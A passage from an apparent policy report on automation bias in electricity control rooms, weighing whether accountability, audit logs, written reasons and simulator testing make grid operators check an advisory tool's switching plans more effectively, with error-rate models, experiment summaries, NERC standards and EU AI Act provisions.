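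But the process reviewer should not praise every four-minute check. If the line had been three minutes from its limit, the same check would have been a mistake. The check would also have been poor if the operator had spent those minutes rereading the tool's own table. A reviewer who records only that a check took place would approve both, and operators would learn to check for show.

The reviewer can also help operators decide when the four-minute check is worthwhile. If one in 20 of the tool's recommendations is bad, operators who check every one will need an average of 80 minutes to find each fault, even if they miss none. If one in five is bad on gusty evenings, they will need 20 minutes. A reviewer who weighs these times against the harm an overload would do might recommend the full check on gusty evenings and a quick look at the newest forecast on calm ones.

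## Whether accountability improves reliance or only shifts it

Checking can do harm even when the operator has plenty of time. An operator who looks closely at a sound switching plan may find a reason to doubt it, override it, and unnecessarily pay a power station to reduce its output. Accountability improves reliance only if it helps operators reject bad advice more than it leads them to reject good advice.

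### When more checking means fewer errors

Suppose an advisory tool is wrong with probability p. The operator checks a share c of its recommendations and accepts the rest. When the operator checks a wrong recommendation, they catch the mistake and decide correctly with probability h. When they check a correct one, they override it with probability f.

The operator will adopt bad advice if they did not check it or missed the mistake, which happens with probability p(1 − ch). They will reject good advice with probability (1 − p)cf. The final error rate is the sum:

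E = p(1 − ch) + (1 − p)cf

An operator who never checks has an error rate of p. Checking lowers it only if the mistakes caught, pch, outnumber the good recommendations rejected, (1 − p)cf. The share checked cancels out, which leaves

f < ph / (1 − p)

How much the operator checks therefore determines how far the error rate moves, but not whether it rises or falls.

Take a tool that is wrong 6% of the time, like the aid in the flight task, and an operator who catches 80% of the mistakes they check. The limit on f is then about 0.051, so checking does harm if the operator overrides more than about one in 20 of the sound recommendations they check. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published values of h and f for grid operators. Over 10,000 recommendations, they give these results:

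| Share checked | Sound advice overridden after a check | Bad advice adopted | Good advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 30% | 2% | 456 | 56 | 512 |
| 90% | 2% | 168 | 169 | 337 |
| 30% | 8% | 456 | 226 | 682 |
| 90% | 8% | 168 | 677 | 845 |

If the operator overrides 2% of the sound advice they check, checking 90% of recommendations instead of 30% cuts the error rate from 5.1% to 3.4%. If they override 8%, the same increase in checking raises the error rate from 6.8% to 8.4%, which is worse than never checking.

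The limit is low because good advice is much more common than bad. With this tool, an operator who checks everything examines nearly 16 sound recommendations for each bad one, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of the sound ones soon outweighs the mistakes caught. For a better tool that is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to 0.8%. On gusty evenings when one recommendation in five is bad, the limit rises to 20%, which is another reason to concentrate checks on those evenings.

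An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad will override both at the same rate. Then h equals f, and checking helps only if the tool is wrong more than half the time.

The formula gives every error equal weight, but a grid company would not. If adopting a bad plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the limit on f rises tenfold, to about 51%, and checking 90% of the advice is worthwhile even when f is 8%. A company might reasonably accept many needless overrides to avoid one overload. The formula also leaves out omission errors, since an operator cannot check advice the tool never gave. Finally, it treats h as fixed, but an operator under pressure to check nearly everything may check each recommendation less thoroughly.

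Accountability could change c, h or f. Researchers who measure only how much people check learn only about c, and those who count only total errors, as Shah and Bliss did, cannot separate changes in h from changes in f. The flight task kept f low because its gauges were always right. Recent experiments with AI advice are a harder test. In many of them, people cannot look up the answer, and researchers record responses to right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, distinguishes a "corrective override", which rejects wrong advice, from a "detrimental override", which rejects right advice.

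### Money and time pressure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the research, notes that several of the methods researchers have tried for improving how people rely on AI had a neutral or negative effect. One of the simplest methods is to give the person deciding more to lose from a mistake.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person answered, saw the AI's advice, and then confirmed or changed the answer. The advice was wrong for half of the 24 reviews. For some reviews, participants earned 50 cents for a correct answer. For others, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer, and for the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

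The threat of losing money made people take more care, at least as measured by time. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The threat made people who received advice with no explanation about 6% less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. Those who received an explanation written by a language model became worse at both resisting bad advice and accepting good advice. A third group, who saw highlights on the words in the review that had most influenced the AI, became better at accepting good advice and no worse at resisting bad advice.

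The time limit did more consistent harm. Accuracy fell, although people used only about 20 of the 30 seconds they had for each review. One participant described going along with the AI on the timed reviews. Haduong and Smith concluded that pressure may be useful but found no consistent benefit from it.

The task may explain why the extra effort achieved so little. Unaided people judge such reviews correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Participants had nothing to consult except the review, so thinking for longer gave them no new evidence about whether the AI was right. An operator who only rereads a GridOptions table is in much the same position.

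Raising the stakes can also make people defer more. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose a made-up bone disease from images of creatures made of blocks. They went through 40 images alone, then again with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. About half the participants stood to lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy and read that the disease was mild. The others stood to lose £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

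The high-stakes group took longer with the AI's help but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. When the AI disagreed with a correct initial diagnosis, the typical participant kept that diagnosis 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance.

People who took longer over an image were much more likely to stick to a correct diagnosis against the AI's advice when the stakes were low, but Johnson's estimates imply that this benefit disappeared when the stakes were high. Anxious people may have spent the extra time talking themselves out of a correct answer. Johnson suggests that they were unsure of their own judgement and may have wanted to share responsibility with the AI.

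With 52 participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, and nobody in either experiment expected to explain a decision. Losing a bonus for a wrong answer is closer to outcome accountability, which earlier laboratory studies had mostly found to be the less helpful kind. The results give companies reason to be cautious about penalising operators for bad outcomes, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of having a colleague question operators' decisions.

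### Paying people to decide for themselves

Economists might expect overreliance even from people who know exactly how good the tool is. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem independently, which takes effort. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and the effort of solving the problem subtracts 0.1. Someone who would be right 90% of the time expects to earn 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 by solving it. Accepting the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time also earns 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. This person therefore has no reason to solve the problem independently unless the AI is right less than 85% of the time, even though they would be right more often than an AI at 85%.

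In general, thinking a decision through is worthwhile only if the person is more accurate than the AI by more than the effort divided by the combined reward for being right and penalty for being wrong. This threshold is lower when checking is easy or mistakes are heavily penalised. This may explain why operators might stop checking a good tool even if they don't trust it too much, and it suggests that rewarding independent judgement could offset the effort.

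Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for correct answers that people chose themselves. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. The screen showed the AI's answer and its confidence, and participants could accept that answer or pick one of 16 categories themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 3 if they had chosen the category themselves. A third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, but their bonus for choosing the category themselves was 6 pence and applied only to photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

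Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance. People accepted the AI's answer for about 51% of photographs without a bonus, 13% with the uniform bonus and 20% with the targeted one. But accuracy changed by only about one percentage point, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the uniform one and 65.3% with the targeted one. A company that judged the bonuses by how seldom its operators accepted the tool's advice would have preferred the uniform one, although it produced the least accurate decisions.

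The targeted bonus helped most on photographs where people had the advantage over the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. On photographs that were equally hard for people and the AI, accuracy fell slightly.

These differences in accuracy are less certain than they look. The overall gain from the targeted bonus was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be indistinguishable from chance with 60 people in each group. The paper reports the gain as highly significant, but that significance appears to depend on how the analysis weighted participants. The fall in reliance is large enough that this doubt doesn't apply to it.

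Some people also only appeared to work independently. With the uniform bonus, people chose to solve a photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of them must have reached the same answer on their own, but others explained that they had agreed with the AI and chosen to solve the photograph only to collect the money.

A grid company that gave operators credit for every independent assessment could expect the same. An operator might accept the tool's plan, open another screen for a few seconds, and record the plan as their own conclusion. In the formula, c would appear to rise while h stayed near zero. Giving credit only for checks on doubtful advice would reduce the temptation to fake assessments, but the company would need a tool that reported its uncertainty, which GridOptions did not do.

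### Recruiters who expected to explain themselves

Financial incentives are a poor substitute for being questioned by a colleague. *Check the box!* (2023) reports an experiment that comes closer, in which 93 people, mostly students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using an AI dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The ratings for each job contained three deliberate mistakes. Two applicants scored too high although they lacked an essential requirement, and one scored too low because the software had not recognised a degree. Participants could find the mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

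The researchers told one group only how the dashboard worked. They warned a second group that similar systems make errors and that checking the ratings was essential. They told a third group that European data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

Members of the third group had good conditions for accountability. They knew before deciding that somebody would ask about their reasoning, and the instructions did not reveal what answer that person would prefer. They also rated a sense of responsibility higher as a reason for checking than the others did, averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 in the group with basic instructions. But they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants.

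The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, warned participants opened about 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with eight in the group with basic instructions and ten in the accountable group. The warned participants' choices were not measurably better either, but they rated their decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did.

This result counts against the advocates, but it is not decisive. Every group averaged more than four correct applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement. The estimate of how many pages the accountable group opened is also uncertain enough that accountability could have increased the number as much as the warning did. Across all groups, participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants, though the most careful people may have done better for other reasons.

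The researchers suggest that participants may have felt responsible for the outcome and not the process. That fits poorly with the instructions, since participants were told to expect questions about their reasoning. The researchers also suggest, more plausibly, that everybody in an experiment expects some evaluation, so announcing it adds little.

The contrast between the groups resembles what Skitka found when she trained students in the flight task. Both the warned and the accountable recruiters were told to verify, but only the warned ones had reason to think the ratings might be wrong. Likewise, an operator who knows that colleagues will ask about a decision but does not know how the tool fails may prepare an explanation without looking for a fault.

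### Following the tool because it is easy to defend

Accountability might even increase overreliance if operators think nobody can blame them for following the system, because they can cite its recommendation as justification.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) found signs of this in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They asked 410 people to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Half needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. The other half had to report it on a loan application, where a lender would examine it, and they felt somewhat more pressure to justify themselves. Participants gave a first estimate, received a figure 6% lower as advice from either a valuation algorithm or an estate agent, and then gave a final estimate.

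The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it fully. Among people who received the algorithm's advice with no information about its accuracy, the average was 0.53 for those deciding whether to sell and 0.72 for those reporting to a lender. Someone who first estimated $200,000 would have received advice of $188,000. At these averages, they would have settled on about $193,600 when deciding whether to sell and $191,400 when reporting to the lender.

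Other participants learned that 90% of the algorithm's valuations were accurate. This raised reliance from 0.53 to 0.65 among those deciding whether to sell, but reliance among the accountable participants, who reported to a lender, stayed at about 0.70. The experiment tested only one accuracy rate, so it remains unknown whether accountable participants would have relied less on a poor algorithm.

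A follow-up with 101 people helps explain the preference. All were reporting to a lender, but some aimed to give an accurate estimate and others an objective one. Of those aiming for accuracy, 37% preferred the algorithm to the estate agent, compared with 54% of those aiming for objectivity, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Participants thought the agent was more prone to bias and the algorithm more prone to error. People who want to appear impartial may therefore choose the source they consider more likely to be wrong.

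The experiment had no correct value for the house, so Aghazadeh and colleagues could not tell whether following the algorithm more was a mistake. Selling a house also differs from applying for a loan in ways other than accountability. Still, their result shows that people can rely more on an algorithm when they expect scrutiny, whereas advocates of accountability need people to rely on it less when its advice is bad.

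People may follow software they know to be wrong even when nobody asks them to explain. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, gave 1,445 online workers image-classification tasks that people could do perfectly without help, but substantial numbers followed wrong recommendations from an AI. In an earlier conference paper covering three studies, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, Liel and Zalmanson (2023) found that workers did this in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, and that they followed an algorithm more readily than identical recommendations from people.

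Part of the explanation was that workers felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI, much as people do when contradicting a group. These workers can already see the right answer, so they do not need more information. Requiring operators to justify every override could add to this discomfort.

Liel and Zalmanson also found that people conformed less when they believed their decisions had large real-life effects. This seems to contradict Johnson, whose participants deferred more when the stakes were high. Task difficulty may explain the difference. When the stakes are high, people may be more willing to act on their own judgment if they can see that the AI is wrong, but more inclined to accept its answer if they are unsure. If so, accountability will help operators who have live measurements that contradict a plan, and may harm those who have only a vague doubt. No experiment has yet tested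 this by varying both stakes and difficulty.

The belief that following the tool protects a person from blame may also be mistaken. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on three representative American samples, testing how the public would view a judge who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's recommendation. The results did not support the expected pattern of blame. However, operators answer to managers and investigators, and the blame they expect affects their decisions whether or not it comes.

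Real judges seem to value the protection from blame that a recommendation gives them. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) cite work by Albright on bail hearings, where a lenient recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk stayed the same. They also cite experiments in which workers relied on AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, apparently because they worried about seeming to contribute nothing. Scrutiny can therefore make people rely on a tool more or less.

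### Tennis officials under review

Almog and colleagues studied tennis officials, whose calls became open to public correction in 2006, when players could first challenge whether a ball had landed in or out. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed the landing point on a large screen, and a wrong call was overturned in front of the crowd. Officials had no advice from the system when they made the call, so the study concerns the prospect of review rather than automation bias. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could compare officials' errors with and without review.

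Overturning an "in" call settles the point, but overturning an "out" call is more awkward because play has already stopped and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it. Officials responded by calling more close balls in. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it.

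Within 100 millimetres of the line, the total error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. The officials mainly replaced a kind of mistake that led to arguments with a kind that did not. They also adjusted during matches. After a public reversal embarrassed them, they tended to avoid the same kind of mistake on their next close calls.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and only 109 of the 698 matches came from before players could challenge. The shift remained when the researchers compared the same events before and after the change, although the estimate was less precise.

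Grid operators could similarly trade one kind of error for another. If reviewers mostly question operators about bad plans they adopted, operators can avoid trouble by overriding the tool more often, since few people will ask whether a rejected plan would have worked. Operators can avoid trouble by following the tool if reviewers mostly question overrides. Either policy would reduce the kind of error the company looks for but might leave the total number of errors unchanged. To find out, the company would have to count both the good advice operators reject and the bad advice they adopt.

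### Blame, monitoring and the right to object

Experiments on accountability usually change several conditions at once. People who expect an interview may also expect to have their actions recorded and to be blamed for mistakes, and any of these expectations could affect how much they follow a tool. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered a trial that would separate some of these effects.

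Participants predict demand for products, see an AI's forecast, and may revise their own. In the first experiment, some learn that they are responsible for the AI's errors, while others learn that a separate team of analysts is. The second experiment will divide accountability into liability (who bears the blame), auditability (whether somebody monitors performance), and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI's output). Each experiment is to have about 400 participants.

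The trial measures both how far people move towards the AI's forecast and how accurate their final forecast is, so it could show whether reliance improves or only changes in amount. The registry lists the trial as ongoing until December 2027 and gives no results. The trial will not show how people respond when they expect a colleague to ask how they decided, because none of its three conditions tests this.

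## Whether logs and written reasons make operators check

A grid company can count the good advice its operators reject and the bad advice they adopt only if it records what the tool advised. Control rooms already record a great deal, because regulators want proof that companies kept the grid secure. Advocates of accountability hope that fuller records would also make operators check more, since having to write down a check gives them a reason to make it. Opponents expect that operators would spend more time typing but check no more than they do now.

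### What North American control rooms must record

NERC's *Transmission Operations*, version 6 of the standard TOP-001, requires transmission companies to act to keep their part of the grid reliable and to have evidence that they did so. The evidence can include dated operator logs and time-stamped voice recordings. Companies must keep both for at least 90 days, and NERC or its regional bodies can examine them when monitoring compliance.

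This evidence is about what the company did. The only way to violate the first requirement is to fail to act. The evidence would be equally good whether an operator opened the right coupler after a careful study or because GridOptions recommended it.

TOP-001 also requires an assessment of the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A company can use a computer log of the times to prove that it carried out these assessments. The seriousness of a violation depends on how many half-hours the company missed in a sample day, from one at the lowest level to four or more at the highest. A log with no missed assessments would not show that an operator read any of the results.

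Another rule in the standard requires reasons only for refusals. A power station or distribution company must comply with a transmission operator's instruction unless it physically cannot or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. If it refuses, it must produce the requirement that justified the refusal. If it complies, it only has to show that it did. This makes sense for instructions because the transmission operator has the authority to give them, but a company that copied the rule for its advisory tools would be treating advice as an order.

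The communications standard, COM-002, comes closer to process accountability. Version 4, NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, covers commands to change or preserve the state of equipment. Someone who receives such a command by telephone must repeat it or ask to hear it again, and the person who gave it must confirm or correct the reply. At least once every 12 months, the company must assess whether its operators follow the protocols and must give them feedback. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved these rules in 2015, and its *Communications Reliability Standards* lists the annual assessment among the ways the rules will improve reliability.

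The assessor judges how an operator gave or received an instruction, regardless of how the switching turned out. Companies can therefore review routine conduct without waiting for an accident, and many have done so for years. Repeating an instruction guards against mishearing it but doesn't show whether the instruction was good. An operator could relay every step of a bad GridOptions plan in perfect form and receive an excellent assessment. The repetition rule would not have covered AEP's calls to FirstEnergy in 2003, because AEP was passing on information, not giving a command.

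Neither standard requires a record of what an advisory tool recommended, what the operator checked it against, or why the operator accepted it. Voice recordings include some checks, such as a call to a substation to ask whether a crew is working there. But when an operator reads a table and picks a plan, that step is not recorded, and the calls that follow are about which switches to open.

The standard requires companies to keep logs and recordings for at least 90 days. That is long enough to review a few ordinary evenings each month, but a company that wants to know whether its operators check less in their second year with a tool than in their first will have to keep the records longer.

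### What the EU's AI Act adds

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

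The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to disregard or override its output and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. In Skitka's flight task, training that covered this bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The articles do not require overseers to record a check or a reason. Their closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. Under a similar rule for switching plans, a reviewer would know who had verified a plan but not what they had looked at.

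In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between those who provide a system and those who use it. In a control room, for example, the provider decides what the software logs, while the grid company decides how busy the operators are and whether anyone discusses the logs with them.

Under the amended *Article 113*, electricity systems that count as high-risk must comply from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline.

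Many advisory tools may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. An AI system used in electricity supply is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems meant solely to assist users or optimise performance. Whether a system is excluded depends on its intended purpose, as defined by its provider. TenneT built GridOptions itself, so its description of the tool could matter. GridOptions seems more likely to count as a safety component if TenneT describes it as a tool for preventing overloads than as one for choosing cheaper switching plans.

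The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* do not settle the question. In these examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. A system that warns the control centre of an approaching outage is also not high-risk, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

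That reasoning considers false alarms but overlooks missing ones. A predictive system that fell silent could mislead operators as FirstEnergy's alarms did.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, also notes that the rules for electricity systems apply only if the company using the system is a designated "critical entity". They exempt systems in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

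A company that does fall under the Act will need to show more than a list of names. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP advises companies to record who reviews the system, what reviewers may decide, what should make them intervene, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This advice would help with a tool that visibly malfunctions, but a GridOptions plan built on an old forecast would look normal.

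### An entry that a reviewer can use

NERC's standards mainly produce records of what people did, and the AI Act will produce records of what some software did. To judge reliance, a reviewer needs to know what happened in between. Take an operator who adopts a switching plan at five past eight in the evening. These two entries describe the same action:

| | Entry recording the action | Entry also recording the check |
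|---|---|---|
| Advice | – | GridOptions plan 4, based on the 17:00 wind forecast |
| Independent check | – | Security study with the 19:30 forecast; call to the substation |
| Result | – | Highest line loading 96%, compared with 91% in the table; no crew at the coupler |
| Action | Adopted plan 4; coupler to open at 13:00 | Adopted plan 4; coupler to open at 13:00 |
| Reason | – | Still within limits and needs least switching; will change to plan 7 if the morning forecast is windier |

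The short entry would satisfy an auditor checking whether the company had acted, but it would look the same if the operator had adopted the first plan in the table without reading it. The longer entry shows a reviewer that the operator used information from outside the tool, found that the tool was too optimistic, and had a sensible reason to go ahead anyway.

Software can fill in the advice and the action, including the age of the forecast, which operators might not think to write down. The operator has to supply the rest. The result is probably the most useful field, because an operator can't enter the loading under the newer forecast without obtaining it or inventing it, and a reviewer can check the figure against the stored study. The reason shows whether the operator considered what the result means or just copied "96%" onto the form.

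The last part of that reason, about changing to plan 7, also helps whoever works the next morning, because they know what to look for and what to do if they find it.

Unlike the short entry, entries of this kind would let a company estimate some of the quantities that determine whether checking reduces errors. The company could use the check field to calculate the share of recommendations that operators verify. If engineers later recalculated the plans with the measured flows, the company could also learn how often checks exposed bad advice and how often they led operators to reject good advice.

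Even the longer entry works only when operators have advice to write about, and FirstEnergy's alarm software gave none. To catch a silent failure, a company would need a prompt to check that doesn't depend on the software. Once or twice a shift, at irregular times, operators could compare a few live measurements with the alarm display and log what they found. On the afternoon of the blackout, this comparison might have revealed a line that had disconnected without an alarm.

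### Reasons written before and after acting

Writing down reasons can change a decision only if the operator does it before the decision is final. An operator who has nothing to enter in the check field can then still open the newest forecast. By the end of the shift, an empty field may embarrass the operator, but it is too late to change the decision. The operator also knows by then which plan they chose, and perhaps how it turned out, so they may remember mainly the facts that fit.

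Operators who write their reasons after acting resemble the people in Tetlock's political-opinion experiment who had already taken a position. Filling in the form encourages them to defend the choice they have made.

Even if operators must fill in a form before they confirm a plan, they may have already decided by the time it appears. Some will choose a plan as soon as they see the options, then fill in the form only so that they can confirm it. Their reasons would still be rationalisations, even though the log would show that they wrote them before acting.

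A company could therefore ask the operator one question before GridOptions displays its table, such as which hour has the strongest wind in the newest forecast. The operator would then read the plans with that hour in mind and would notice if the tool had based them on a calm afternoon. Answering would take less time than writing a justification, and the operator would not yet have a plan to defend.

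Recording reasons early can also make people feel bound by what they have signed. If the wind forecast changes at ten o'clock, an operator who wrote at eight that plan 4 was safe may be slow to admit that it no longer is. Asking operators to record what would change their decision should help. An operator who has written "will change to plan 7 if the morning forecast is windier" can abandon plan 4 without contradicting the entry.

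Later entries are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for earlier ones. An electronic log can prevent doubt like that over FirstEnergy's 14:14 entry by timestamping each sentence as it is written and showing additions separately. Reviewers would then know which reasons the operator gave before learning the outcome.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Companies that ask for written reasons may prefer to ask only when an operator overrides the tool. If the tool is good, overrides are less common than acceptances, so this rule would save time. Engineers also learn a lot from operators' reasons for refusing a plan.

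An experiment on checking an AI's work suggests that this would be a mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen included a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from the table, and the workers had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they could decide where the errors would be. Some workers could reject a figure just by marking it incorrect, while the rest also had to type in the right one.

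The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Workers who had to type a replacement rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures.

These effects roughly cancelled out. Workers who had to type a replacement were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for workers' age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. More than half of the figures were wrong, so for accuracy to hold up, the rate of needless rejections must have fallen by more than the rate of missed errors rose. The extra work made workers more inclined to accept the AI's figures, whether right or wrong.

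If a tool is usually right, rejecting its advice less often might reduce total errors. But operators who trust such a tool probably reject little of its good advice already, so they have few wrongful rejections left to avoid. They could still become much less likely to reject its bad advice, and one bad switching plan may do more harm than several needless payments to power stations.

Explaining an override to colleagues is harder than typing a number from a table. Beck and colleagues mention having to provide a justification as another burden that can steer people towards the easier answer. They also point to survey research in which people learn which answers lead to follow-up questions and start to avoid them. Operators who must explain only their overrides will therefore probably override less, including when the tool is wrong. The effect may be weaker than among online workers because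 operators have a professional duty to get the decision right, or stronger because a manager could read what they write.

Asking for the same information after an acceptance would remove most of this pressure, provided that "the tool recommended it" does not count as a reason. But a form for every recommendation would take up too much of a shift. A better approach is to base the requirement on operating conditions. If the form appears for every plan on gusty evenings and for a few random plans on calm ones, operators cannot avoid it by accepting the recommendation. Three forms in a shift, at three minutes each, would take nine minutes.

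Engineers can still find out why operators refuse plans by asking the next day, so that having to explain a refusal doesn't make it slower than accepting the plan.

The experiment also shows that a form can do little to help someone who lacks the knowledge to find a fault. Workers caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. A grid operator may likewise notice that a plan uses yesterday's forecast but miss that it leaves too little voltage margin, even if the form provides plenty of space for reasons.

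Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. With a log that recorded results as well as actions, a company could see whether its sceptics are catching faults or merely overriding advice more often.

### Emergencies

Operators should not have to write down their reasons while a line is overloading. TOP-001 sets time limits for breaches of the most critical operating limits, and time spent typing counts towards them. Requiring written reasons in an emergency would probably lead to worse decisions and poor reasons.

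Operators can speak while they work, however. COM-002 requires them to repeat instructions even in an emergency, so the industry already accepts that talking can be worth a few seconds' delay. An operator who tells a substation to open a coupler could add that the live loading is 104%, which matches the tool's figure. The voice recording would capture the statement and its time, and the person at the other end could object.

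The operator can complete the log afterwards and mark the entry as written later. The late entry is likely to make the decision look tidier than it was, but reviewers can compare it with the recording. The company has to keep the recording past the 90 days, since a long investigation may not be finished by then.

Some emergencies also leave more time than people feel they have. A display of the time remaining would help operators decide whether to check before acting and help reviewers judge that decision fairly.

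### Ticked boxes and stock phrases

A box labelled "advice verified" is the easiest kind of record to make and probably the least useful, because ticking it takes a second whether or not the operator has checked anything. Someone who ticks it 20 times a shift will tick it 4,000 times in 200 shifts. In Skitka's flight task, the word "Verify" beside each directive made no difference even to students seeing it for the first time.

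Written fields can also become a formality. Operators will find a sentence that nobody questions, such as "checked against forecast, no concerns", and paste it into every entry. The entries will then make it look as if every operator checks all the advice, whether or not they do.

Asking less often should slow this down, as should asking for a figure that the operator can find only outside the tool. Somebody also has to read the answers. Suppose an operator invents the check in one out of five entries, and a reviewer compares ten random entries with the stored forecasts and telephone records. If the comparison always exposes an invented check, the reviewer has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the operator invents only one in 20, the chance falls to 40%. A sample this small will therefore usually catch an operator who invents checks regularly, but will often miss one who does so occasionally,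 which is a less serious problem.

Operators should know about these comparisons in advance. If they discover by accident that someone has been matching their entries against telephone records, they may conclude that the log exists to catch them out.

Repeated wording in a log can be accurate. On 40 calm evenings, the right check may be to look at the newest forecast, and the truthful result may be "no change" every time. If a reviewer demands new wording, operators will vary what they write without checking more. It makes more sense to ask whether each entry was true on the evening it was written. If the entries were all true for months, the company might stop requiring them on calm evenings.

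### Log entries written by AI

Software could do much of this writing for operators. NERC's 2024 survey on AI in grid operations included log-writing among the uses it rated. A language model could draft an entry from switching records and telephone transcripts, and the operator would only have to approve it.

The systems that grid companies have described are more limited. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, lists two machine-learning tools it uses. One forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible users, and the other detects unusual market prices. ERCOT thinks language models could be useful supporting tools under expert oversight, but warns that they have had little training on power systems and that their reliance on probabilities makes them less dependable for critical work.

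Security rules are another obstacle. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US energy laboratory, states that NERC's rules on protecting critical infrastructure do not currently allow cloud services. It proposes a language model that companies could run on site, even on a laptop.

An AI that drafts the factual parts of an entry could make the record more complete, because it would not omit details such as the age of the forecast or the time of a telephone call. Operators would also have more time for the check itself, which partly answers the objection that requiring written justifications takes attention away from the grid.

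An operator who has to explain a choice may discover, while looking for the words, that they have no good reason for it. If the software drafts the explanation, the operator loses that chance. The draft may say that the plan keeps all lines within limits and needs little switching, which only repeats the tool's justification for its advice. The log would then contain the software's reasoning under the operator's name, and an investigator might later blame the operator for it.

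The draft is also automated output that operators have to check. They can approve it with a click but have to type to correct it, much as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so they will probably let some mistakes stand. An error in a switching time might be harmless, but a sentence recording a check that never took place would mislead everyone who later used the log.

Companies could let the software draft the advice and action fields and leave the check, result and reason fields to the operator, who could dictate them if typing is too slow. The log should show which words came from the software and keep the original draft beside the final version. If an operator has approved 300 drafts without changing a word, a reviewer can compare a few of them with the recordings.

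## Using and testing accountability in simulator training

Before requiring interviews or written reasons, a grid company can use a simulator to test whether accountability makes operators check automated advice better. A training simulator reproduces the control room's displays and the network's behaviour, so trainers can give operators wrong advice without risking anyone's electricity supply. The trainers also know exactly which advice was wrong, which a company seldom knows on a real shift. Most companies would not have to buy anything new, since Bose, Podmore and Spanel describe simulator lessons as common in control centres.

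### What NERC requires of operator training

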